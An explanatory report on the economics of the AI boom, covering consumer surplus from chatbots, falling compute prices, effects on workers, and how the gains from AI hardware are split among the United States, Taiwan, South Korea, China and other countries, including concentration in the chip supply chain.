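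In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay much more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Global Crossing, which had reported assets of $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a company from Singapore bought most of it for $250 million. The new owner could therefore charge much less than the original investors had needed to, and cheap capacity helped make services such as online video possible.

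If cloud companies build too many data centers, the price of compute should also fall, which would help users and any developers that survive. But much of the equipment would not last nearly as long as a railway or a fiber-optic cable. The buildings and power connections could be useful for decades, but by the early 2030s many of the processors bought in 2026 may not be worth the electricity they use.

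## How much of the gain goes to users?

About three-quarters of the American chatbot users in a March 2026 survey had no paid subscription, so what they gain doesn't appear in any company's revenue. Economists have to estimate it in other ways.

### What happens when a price halves

Suppose five people would pay up to $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for a chatbot, and each user costs the developer $4 a month to serve. If the developer charges $24 a month, three of them buy it, and their consumer surplus is $26 + $16 + $6 = $48 a month.

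| Monthly price | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Developer's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 3 | $72 | $48 | $60 | $108 |
| $12 | 4 | $48 | $92 | $32 | $124 |

Halving the price makes users $44 better off. Of this, $36 comes from the developer, which now receives $12 less from each of its three existing customers. The other $8 goes to a fourth person, who wouldn't pay the old price but buys at the new one. The total gain rises by only $16, and revenue falls by a third despite the extra customer.

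### What innovators kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the social benefit of their innovations. He used data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, measuring the benefit by productivity growth and estimating how much of it companies kept as profit above a normal return on their capital. He concluded that innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and that this profit shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals caught up.

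Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20 percent less each year after. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, all the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the benefit to society is worth $1,100. The innovator's share is 2.3 percent, close to Nordhaus's figure.

The estimate is rough. The 20 percent rate was partly a judgment, and it is hard to tell how much of a company's profit is a normal return. Productivity also grows because of better education and publicly funded research, which private innovators didn't pay for. And an average for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one industry, so AI developers could capture much more than 2.2 percent, or lose money.

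### What chatbots are worth to Americans

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. In a presentation, Collis calculated this by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. Their newspaper article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compares this surplus with roughly $7 billion in U.S. revenue for four leading suppliers. Collis concluded that about 93 percent of the gains went to consumers.

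For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave a demand curve, and the area under it gave the average compensation users would need. A subscriber who gives up AI also stops paying for it, so the answers should already reflect the price.

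| Survey | Average compensation per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, for 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly less than in March | More than in March | $183 billion |

The July 2026 figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which attributes most of the growth since March to new users.

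These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, but the average was $124.50. About 12 percent of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the average. If they would have accepted $100, the total would fall from $172 billion to about $106 billion. If some of them would have wanted thousands of dollars, the total is too low.

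Nobody in the survey lost access to AI, and people may misjudge what they would do with real money at stake. They also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so developers could not collect $183 billion by charging for what is now free. The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once, and someone who wants $100 to live without AI for a month might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini without being paid.

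The method also measures what AI is worth to each person separately. A student may want a chatbot mainly because her classmates have one, in which case she might be no worse off if the whole class, including her, lost access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they don't count wider effects such as faster science, addiction or lost expertise.

Collis's 93 percent is probably out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone now bring in almost $120 billion a year worldwide, much of it from businesses. It also isn't comparable with Nordhaus's estimate, because Collis counts all revenue as the developers' gain. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2024 and 2025, so its investors paid for some of its users' surplus.

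### Why bills rise while AI gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

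The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of answering benchmark questions is an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, which may need several attempts and a person to check the result.

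However, customers change what they buy. Suppose a company uses AI to answer 1,000 simple questions a month at 10 cents each, for $100. A year later, the same 1,000 answers cost less than $8. But AI agents can now also do longer tasks, and the company uses them for 500 a month at $1 each, so its monthly bill rises to about $508.

The market as a whole looks similar. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to hundreds of models. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed because they kept moving to better models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also found that prices fell rapidly for cheap and mid-range models but showed no clear trend for the top ones.

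Lower prices alone probably don't explain the growth in spending. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent price cut by one seller of a model raises its sales by slightly more than 10 percent, partly by taking sales from other sellers. New abilities seem to matter more. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that companies expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, attributes part of the increase to the switch from fixed licenses to pricing by use.

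### Are companies getting their money's worth?

AI speeds up some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. But most companies have yet to see much effect overall. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

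Both findings can be right. If half of a company's employees use AI for a tenth of their work, and it cuts the time for that work by 30 percent, the company saves only 1.5 percent of its total working time.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most companies used AI widely but not deeply, mainly through paid subscriptions. Executives thought their workers' productivity had risen more than their companies' revenue implied, probably because new revenue takes time to arrive. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services.

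These surveys mostly describe AI before agents could do long tasks reliably, so they may understate what companies gain now. For the same reason, a September 2025 projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, may be too low. It projected that AI would make the American economy only 1.5 percent larger by 2035. But spending more on AI doesn't guarantee results. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of AI a month after an executive saw no clear productivity gain to justify the cost.

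### Profit, lower prices or wages?

Suppose accounting firms charge $100 for a tax return that costs them $90 to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to $70. The first firm to use AI can keep charging $100 and make a $30 profit. Once its rivals use AI too, they undercut each other until the price is about $80. Each firm then makes about $10 per return, as it did before AI, and its customers save about $20.

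The $20 could also go elsewhere. If few accountants can reliably check the AI's work, firms will compete to hire them and their wages will rise. If only one developer sells AI good enough for tax returns, it can charge the firms almost $20 per return. And if a town has only one accounting firm, that firm may keep most of the savings for years.

Most companies can buy the same AI models as their rivals, so in competitive industries customers should eventually get much of the benefit, though there is little direct evidence of this yet. Baslandze and colleagues find higher revenue for a given amount of labor and capital, but a company can achieve that either by working more efficiently or by raising its prices. If it passes all its savings on to customers, the improvement may not show up in this measure at all.

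### Workers who lose

The clearest warning sign is a fall in employment among young workers. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The Stanford researchers attributed the fall to AI, but a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank found that hiring for such jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. AI may have made an existing decline worse.

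The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their companies by an average of 0.7 percent over three years. That would be about 950,000 jobs across private American employers. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

Even if total losses are small compared with users' gains, they fall on far fewer people. Someone who loses a $50,000 job and finds another at $40,000 is $10,000 a year worse off. The median chatbot user gains $11 a month, or about $130 a year. Cheaper goods and services would help the displaced worker a little, but nothing in a competitive market makes the winners compensate the losers.

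### If investors stopped paying

To cover its 2025 costs without losing customers or cutting spending, OpenAI would have had to charge 2.6 times as much, but at the rate Epoch AI reports, the cost of a given capability falls by that factor in less than five months. Paying customers already seem to cover the cost of serving them, and investors mainly pay for new models. Without investors, users would probably keep most of what they have now but wait longer for improvements.

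People who pay little or nothing are more exposed, because a developer short of money could restrict its free service or show more advertisements. Heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions have already lost some of their discount. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run the agent program OpenClaw under their ordinary plans and charged for that use by the token instead.

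### If a few developers could raise prices

Developers of closed models already have some power over prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet made up less than 30 percent of use on OpenRouter. More than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes customers' willingness to pay more partly to the cost of switching and partly to their desire for a supplier they can hold accountable.

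But the market has become more competitive. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 5,000 for two equal companies and 2,000 for five. Du found that this sum fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, although its customers may switch more readily than most.

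Collis's figures for 2024 give a rough idea of what American users could lose if one company controlled every AI tool and charged them all the same price, assuming people would pay as much to keep AI as they would demand to give it up.

| Monthly price | Users who would stay | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 42% | $8 billion |
| $150 | 28% | $41 billion |
| $400 | 12% | $48 billion |

At $400 a month, the company would take about half of the estimated $97 billion surplus, and 88 percent of users would give up AI. Real customers would probably pay less.

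Open-weight models make high prices hard to sustain, because more than 20 companies may offer the same model and none can charge much above cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models restrain the prices of closed ones even when few customers switch, because the threat of switching is credible. Open models best protect people with ordinary tasks. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that developers will respond to cheap open models by cutting prices for mid-range users, while the customers who value AI most stay with premium models. Those customers have the most surplus to lose if the leading developers raise prices.

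## Which countries gain?

Taiwan has no leading AI developer, but its government expects its economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). That would be its fastest growth since 1978. Taiwan gains mainly by selling what AI companies need. A country can also gain by owning shares in AI companies or by using AI to produce more.

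### One server in three countries' accounts

A country's GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items already include them, so buying something from abroad doesn't in itself reduce GDP.

Suppose an American cloud company buys a server from a Taiwanese assembler for $100. Of this, $50 goes to the American company that designed the processor, $20 to a South Korean memory maker, and $30 to the Taiwanese companies that manufacture the processor and assemble the server. This example leaves out taxes and all other suppliers.

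| | United States | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Exports | $50 | $100 | $20 |
| Imports | $100 | $70 | $0 |
| Added to GDP | $50 | $30 | $20 |

American investment rises by $100 but American GDP by only $50, all of it from the design.

GNI depends on who owns the companies. Suppose $12 of Taiwan's $30 and $16 of South Korea's $20 is profit, and Americans own three-quarters of the Taiwanese companies and half of the South Korean one. If the companies pay out all their profit as dividends, $17 goes to American shareholders. The purchase then adds $67 to American GNI, $21 to Taiwan's and $12 to South Korea's.

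If the companies pay out only a quarter of their profit, the figures are about $54, $28 and $18. The rest of the profit still belongs to the shareholders, whose shares should rise in value. But when a foreign investor owns less than 10 percent of a company, national accountants count the investor's share of undistributed profit as income of the company's home country. GNI can therefore make Taiwan and South Korea look richer than their residents are.

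The $50 for the design is the hardest part to record. The processor can go from the factory to the assembler without entering the United States, so no customs office records an American export. Statisticians have to rely on what the company reports about its business abroad. The company may also have moved the rights to its design to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. If an Irish subsidiary receives the $50, Irish GDP rises by $50 and American GDP doesn't rise, even if all the engineers work in California. American GNI still rises, because the subsidiary belongs to an American company. Ireland's reported GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved such assets there.

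The server also continues to affect the American economy after it is bought. Under the earlier assumptions about cloud companies' investment, a $100 server has to bring in about $35 a year for five years. That revenue can add to American GDP every year, but only if customers pay it, whereas the Taiwanese and South Korean companies get their money either way.

### How much does AI investment add to American growth?

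Most AI hardware in American data centers comes from abroad. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) estimates that the United States imports about 90 percent of its high-tech equipment, mainly from East Asia. Computing components make up as much as three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. If both figures are right, up to about two-thirds of spending on an AI data center goes to imports.

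Economists disagree about how much AI contributes to growth largely because they treat these imports differently. CSIS notes that without information processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Calculations like this led to claims that AI accounted for as much as 92 percent of growth. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* contrasts these claims with the view of Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in 2025 once imports are subtracted. Joseph Politano, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, put the contribution at 0.2 percentage points of 2.2 percent growth.

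Later estimates also vary. James Knightley, an economist at ING, calculated technology investment's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 without subtracting imports. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen adjusted for imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). They estimated that AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the first quarter's annualized GDP growth of 2.1 percent, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

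| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of American growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest claim in TechRadar | 2025 | No | 92% |
| Knightley, all technology investment | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 35% |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | 9% |
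| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | About zero |

Soto and colleagues had to estimate AI spending from broader categories because the national accounts have no separate line for it. Their total includes software and power facilities unrelated to AI. They also subtract only part of computer imports, since consumers buy some of those computers. Both choices could explain why their estimate is higher than Politano's, though the two estimates also cover different periods.

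Estimates that ignore imports, such as the 92 percent figure, clearly overstate what AI investment adds to American production. But an accounting share can't show how much the economy would have grown without AI. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Pantheon found the decline in other equipment spending worryingly broad. If AI had not attracted so much money, some of it might have gone into factories or housing, which use more American labor. However, the Cato Institute (2026) points out that imported servers support the boom, so without them there would also be less American construction and software.

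Investment also raises growth only while it is increasing. Suppose American companies spend $400 billion on data centers one year and $500 billion in each of the next two, with two-thirds going to imports. The increase adds about $33 billion to GDP in the second year. In the third year, the spending adds nothing to growth, even though companies spend as much as in the second.

### Taiwan and South Korea

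Taiwan's GDP was 14.39 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元* (黃, 2026) reports that investment contributed 6.41 percentage points of this growth, more than the 4.84 points from exports minus imports. Much of the boom therefore comes from companies building new capacity, which will pay off only if demand for AI hardware lasts. Taiwan's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 36 percent, so part of its gain goes to the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

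Taiwan's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays, was $68.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Newtalk新聞's *第3季經常帳順差創歷年次高 民眾愛出國旅行支出寫新高* (2026). That is about a quarter of what Taiwan produces in three months.

South Korea's surplus is even larger. Xinhua's *S. Korea's current account surplus hits all-time high in September* (2026) reports that it reached $340.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, four times as much as in the same months of 2025. In September, exports rose 92.4 percent from a year earlier and imports rose 29.4 percent. The third-quarter surplus alone was larger than the surplus for all of 2025, and the central bank expects more than $450 billion for the full year (The Korea Times' *Korea posts record high current account surplus of over $60 bil* (2026)). That would be almost a quarter of South Korea's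 2025 GDP.

Growth in real GDP understates South Korea's gain because real GDP excludes price changes. Suppose a country exports 100 memory chips at $1 each and uses the money to import 100 liters of oil at $1 each. If the price of chips doubles, the country can import 200 liters without making more chips. Its real GDP hasn't changed, but its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) have doubled. South Korea's terms of trade have very probably improved, since SK Hynix's record profit came mostly from higher prices.

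Taiwan's terms of trade may hardly have changed. *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that in August Taiwan's statistics agency expected the value of goods exports to rise by 41 percent in 2026 and that of goods imports by 42 percent. The agency expected the volume of both exports and imports, including services, to rise by about 21 percent. These forecasts imply that export and import prices both rise by roughly 16 or 17 percent. Taiwan charges more for its servers but also pays more for the memory inside them. It therefore gains mainly by selling more, while South Korea gains from much higher export prices.

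A similar pattern appeared in earlier American technology booms. Using data from 1993 to 2019, Fiori and colleagues estimated that when better equipment led American companies to invest more, GDP in Taiwan and South Korea rose by more than expected from their overall trade with the United States. GDP rose by a similar amount in Mexico, which assembles equipment for the American market. Canada gained much less, even though it trades heavily with the United States.

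A country with a current account surplus is saving more than it invests at home and acquiring assets abroad, so the surplus isn't money that households can spend. 三立新聞網's *AI推升出口 明年超額儲蓄估破11兆、投資同步創高* (2026) reports a forecast that Taiwan's excess saving will be over 11 trillion Taiwan dollars in 2027, more than the 9.2 trillion it is expected to invest at home. Some of that money returns to the United States, the main AI customer. TSMC, for example, has committed $165 billion to its factories in Arizona.

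### Who gets the suppliers' profits?

Foreign investors own nearly three-quarters of TSMC, roughly half of Samsung and slightly more than half of SK Hynix. Their stakes have been around these levels in recent years. A large part of the profit from Taiwanese and South Korean hardware therefore belongs to investors in other countries, many of them Americans. Some American savers have gained from the memory shortage that raised costs for American cloud companies.

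The suppliers' home countries tax the profit before foreign shareholders receive any of it. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together made about $143 billion in operating profit in the third quarter. At South Korea's top national rate of 25 percent, they would owe about $36 billion in tax on that, although credits for building chip factories reduce the actual amount. At Taiwan's rate of 20 percent, TSMC would owe about $5 billion on its quarterly operating profit. Part of the remaining profit also goes to the public, because South Korea's national pension fund and a Taiwanese government fund own shares.

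Some employees have also gained a lot. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to put a tenth of its operating profit into bonuses. If the agreement still applies, bonuses from the third quarter of 2026 alone would total about $6.3 billion, or more than $180,000 for each of its roughly 34,000 employees.

Most workers are employed outside the booming industries. In the third quarter, Taiwan's manufacturing output grew by 21 percent and its securities firms' revenue by 77 percent, but hotels and restaurants grew by only 1.5 percent, according to 黃. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research also found that the gains were concentrated among AI suppliers (EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026)).

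Taiwan's household incomes rose more slowly than its economy in 2025. GDP grew by 8.76 percent after inflation, while 蕃新聞 reports that median disposable income per person grew by only 3.2 percent before inflation. The mean grew by 7.4 percent, which suggests that people with high incomes gained the most. But the official ratio of rich to poor households' incomes fell slightly, so the evidence on inequality is mixed.

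The benefits may have spread since then. In late 2025, AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2025) described demand outside high technology as weak. By the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending was growing by 5.5 percent a year, helped by wages, dividends and a rising stock market. The government also plans cash payments to residents, which it expects to support spending in 2027, according to 蕃新聞's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026).

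### The United States

Americans gain most clearly as owners of the American companies that lead in processors, cloud computing and AI models. American households' net worth rose by 5 percent after inflation in 2025. Research by Bigot and Espic, cited in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, attributes about half of that year's 2 percent growth in consumption to greater wealth.

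If this is right, AI has raised American GDP by encouraging shareholders to spend more. Calculations based on investment and imports leave out this effect. But AI is only one reason for the rise in wealth, and a fall in share prices would reverse the effect. The gains are also very unequal, because the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

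The people who pay for the AI boom may not profit from it. When a data center opens nearby, a family without shares can face higher electricity bills while an investor in another country benefits from the profits. The family's gain depends on construction jobs, local taxes and how useful AI is to them.

### China

American private investors put about $109 billion into AI in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as Chinese private investors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The gap in total investment is smaller because the Chinese state also invests heavily. The same article cites an estimate that the state spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade.

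China's shareholders have gained less than America's. CSIS calculates that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27 percent of Nvidia's value. As with electric cars, China's broad subsidies tend to benefit customers more than shareholders. Local governments provide most of this support, so local taxpayers bear much of the cost.

China also sells AI hardware. The 钛媒体 commentary *美国AI崛起，先便宜了亚洲？* says that Chinese exports of optical components, cooling equipment and power supplies for servers mostly grew by more than 50 percent in the first five months of 2026, but it gives no source for its figures. These parts are less scarce than advanced chips, so they probably earn much lower margins.

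China is also building its own chip industry, partly because American export controls limit what it can buy. Doing so can raise GDP without making the country better off. Suppose a Chinese company could import a server for $60 but has to buy a domestic one that does the same work for $100. Production in China rises by $100, whereas importing the server would have added nothing. But the company has $40 less to spend on other things, and the people who built the server could have been making something else. The policy makes China better off only if Chinese chips become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, or if a secure supply is worth the extra cost.

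China's largest gain may come from using AI in its factories, where it already has far more robots than the United States. China's government wants GDP per person to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires growth of almost 4.2 percent a year from 2026. The workforce is shrinking, so most of that growth has to come from higher productivity.

Chinese developers earn relatively little from users abroad. A study by the American research institute RAND, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American models received 93 percent of visits to major chatbot websites in August 2025. Chinese models received about 6 percent, after briefly reaching 13 percent when DeepSeek released R1. These figures exclude companies that run downloaded Chinese models, but those companies often pay the developers nothing.

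### Smaller positions in the supply chain

ASML gives the Netherlands control of an essential technology, but the company is small compared with the Dutch economy. Its 2025 revenue was less than 3 percent of Dutch GDP, and part of that paid for foreign components such as mirrors made by Zeiss in Germany. TSMC's revenue equals about 17 percent of Taiwan's GDP. ASML's employees and Dutch suppliers gain a great deal, but the rest of the country benefits much less.

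Japan makes about 90 percent of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive materials that chip makers use to print circuits. A chip factory may be unable to operate without them, but it spends far more on machines and buildings. Unless Japanese companies charge much more for photoresists, Japan's control of this market gives it more political influence than income.

The Gulf states are trying to gain in all three ways. They sell land and cheap energy to data center operators, and Saudi Arabia has announced a $100 billion AI program. They also own stakes in AI companies through Abu Dhabi's MGX fund, which has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which has invested in Anthropic. Governments control these funds, so the profits go first to the state. If a foreign company owns a data center in Abu Dhabi, the profits count toward the GDP of the United Arab Emirates but toward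 the GNI of the owner's country. Data centers employ few people once they are running, so their main local benefit may be what they pay for electricity.

### Can countries gain more by using AI than by inventing it?

Rebecca Patterson, a former chief investment strategist at the hedge fund Bridgewater, argues in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the United States and China "will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries" of AI, even though they lead in developing it. Patterson still expects both countries to be among the winners. Other countries can gain without a leading model if they control a scarce input or adopt AI quickly. How much a country gains also depends on whether its workers can change jobs, whether its government can afford to retrain them and whether the public accepts the technology.

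The first part of this argument holds for South Korea and Taiwan, at least for now. In the third quarter, the operating profits of Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix came to about $2,750 per resident of South Korea, compared with about $230 per American for Nvidia. Residents didn't receive all of this money, and American companies in other parts of the supply chain made profits too, but the comparison shows how much a scarce input can matter to a smaller country. The memory makers' profits may disappear when the memory shortage ends.

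The evidence about fast adopters is much weaker. Patterson cites a Microsoft report that estimates the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, the United States was 24th, and the average across the countries studied was 16.3 percent. These figures show that a country can use AI widely without inventing it, but not that it earns more as a result, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses it all day.

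The number of AI users is uncertain. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's earlier estimate.

Companies in the euro area still make limited use of AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 percent didn't use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. The firms most often blamed a lack of skills. Adoption also varies across Europe, with Danish businesses eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI. Patterson expects European labor laws to slow adoption but protect workers from sudden job losses. Employees might therefore get a larger share of the gains in Europe than in the United States, but the total gains might be smaller.

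India has many skilled workers and a national digital system for identity and payments, which could help companies deploy AI quickly. But it has far too few data centers for the amount of data it produces, and its electricity network needs heavy investment.

Whether a country gains more from selling AI inputs or from using AI depends on how much AI raises productivity, and estimates vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, which would come to almost 20 percent over a decade.

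Acemoglu's estimate implies a yearly gain for the Netherlands slightly smaller than ASML's operating profit, which is almost 1 percent of Dutch GDP. Anthropic's estimate implies a yearly gain about 20 times that profit. The two estimates measure productivity differently, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high one. But if the true figure is anywhere near the middle, most countries have more to gain from using AI well than from joining its supply chain.

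### Will poorer countries fall further behind?

High-income countries have 17 percent of the world's people but 77 percent of the capacity in data centers that rent out space, according to World Bank figures that Patterson cites. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of that capacity. High-income countries also produced 87 percent of notable AI models and received 91 percent of venture capital funding, so poorer countries have little chance of gaining as sellers or owners.

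Countries could gain from using AI even if they don't build it. In 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led by Eugenio Cerutti modeled how AI might affect incomes around the world. They assumed that a country's gain depends on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the necessary technology and data. Preparedness includes internet access, education and suitable laws. In the model, AI raises growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

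Better preparation probably wouldn't close the gap between rich and poor countries, because more people in poor countries work in farming and other jobs that AI affects less. An earlier IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. In a hypothetical case where AI can make this work 10 percent more productive, a rich country that achieves 80 percent of the potential gain becomes 4.8 percent more productive, while a poor country that achieves half of it gains 1.3 percent. If the poor country became as well prepared as the rich one, its gain would rise to only about 2.1 percent. Cerutti and colleagues also found that better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not eliminate it.

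Both countries gain in this example, so AI can widen the gap between countries and still be positive-sum. The IMF result depends heavily on which jobs AI can affect. Better robots would let AI affect more farming and construction jobs. A clinic with too few doctors might also gain more from a diagnostic program than a well-staffed hospital would. The model covers gains from higher productivity and was not designed to predict windfalls like South Korea's.

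Forecasts about individual countries can go badly wrong even over a few months. In October 2025 the IMF projected that Taiwan's economy would grow by 3.7 percent that year, less than half the growth Taiwan later reported.

The World Bank suggests that poor countries start with cheap, specialized applications, such as programs that help doctors analyze health data or small businesses find customers. Countries can use these without building large data centers, but people need electricity, an internet connection and usually a phone. The memory shortage that is enriching South Korea makes phones more expensive, so the AI boom is raising costs for some of the world's poorest people before they get much use out of AI.

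## How does dependence on a few suppliers change who benefits?

Nearly every advanced AI processor depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, factories run by one Taiwanese company and memory from three others. When buyers can't go elsewhere, these suppliers can charge more or choose whom to serve, and governments with power over them can cut off a rival. A war or an accident could also stop production for everyone.

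### How concentrated is each layer?

The last column of this table is the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The foundry figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) figures are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and the figures for all working memory (DRAM) are from 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). Nvidia's share is a TrendForce estimate in I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*, and the cloud shares are from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

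| Layer | Largest shares | Period | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography | ASML 100% | 2026 | 10,000 |
| Foundries | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Second quarter of 2026 | About 5,300 |
| AI processors | Nvidia about 70% | 2025 | At least 4,900 |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 | About 3,900 |
| All DRAM | Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2,800 |
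| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Third quarter of 2026 | About 1,400 |

Concentration is highest at the start of the supply chain. TSMC has 72.5 percent of the market for chips made to order, but it is even more important to AI than that share suggests, because the market includes simple chips that many factories can make.

The leading supplier can change without making buyers less dependent. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58 to 50 percent in one quarter. The research firm Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung then overtook it (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But buyers still had the same three suppliers, two of them South Korean. A war in Korea would threaten more than 80 percent of the supply, whichever company led.

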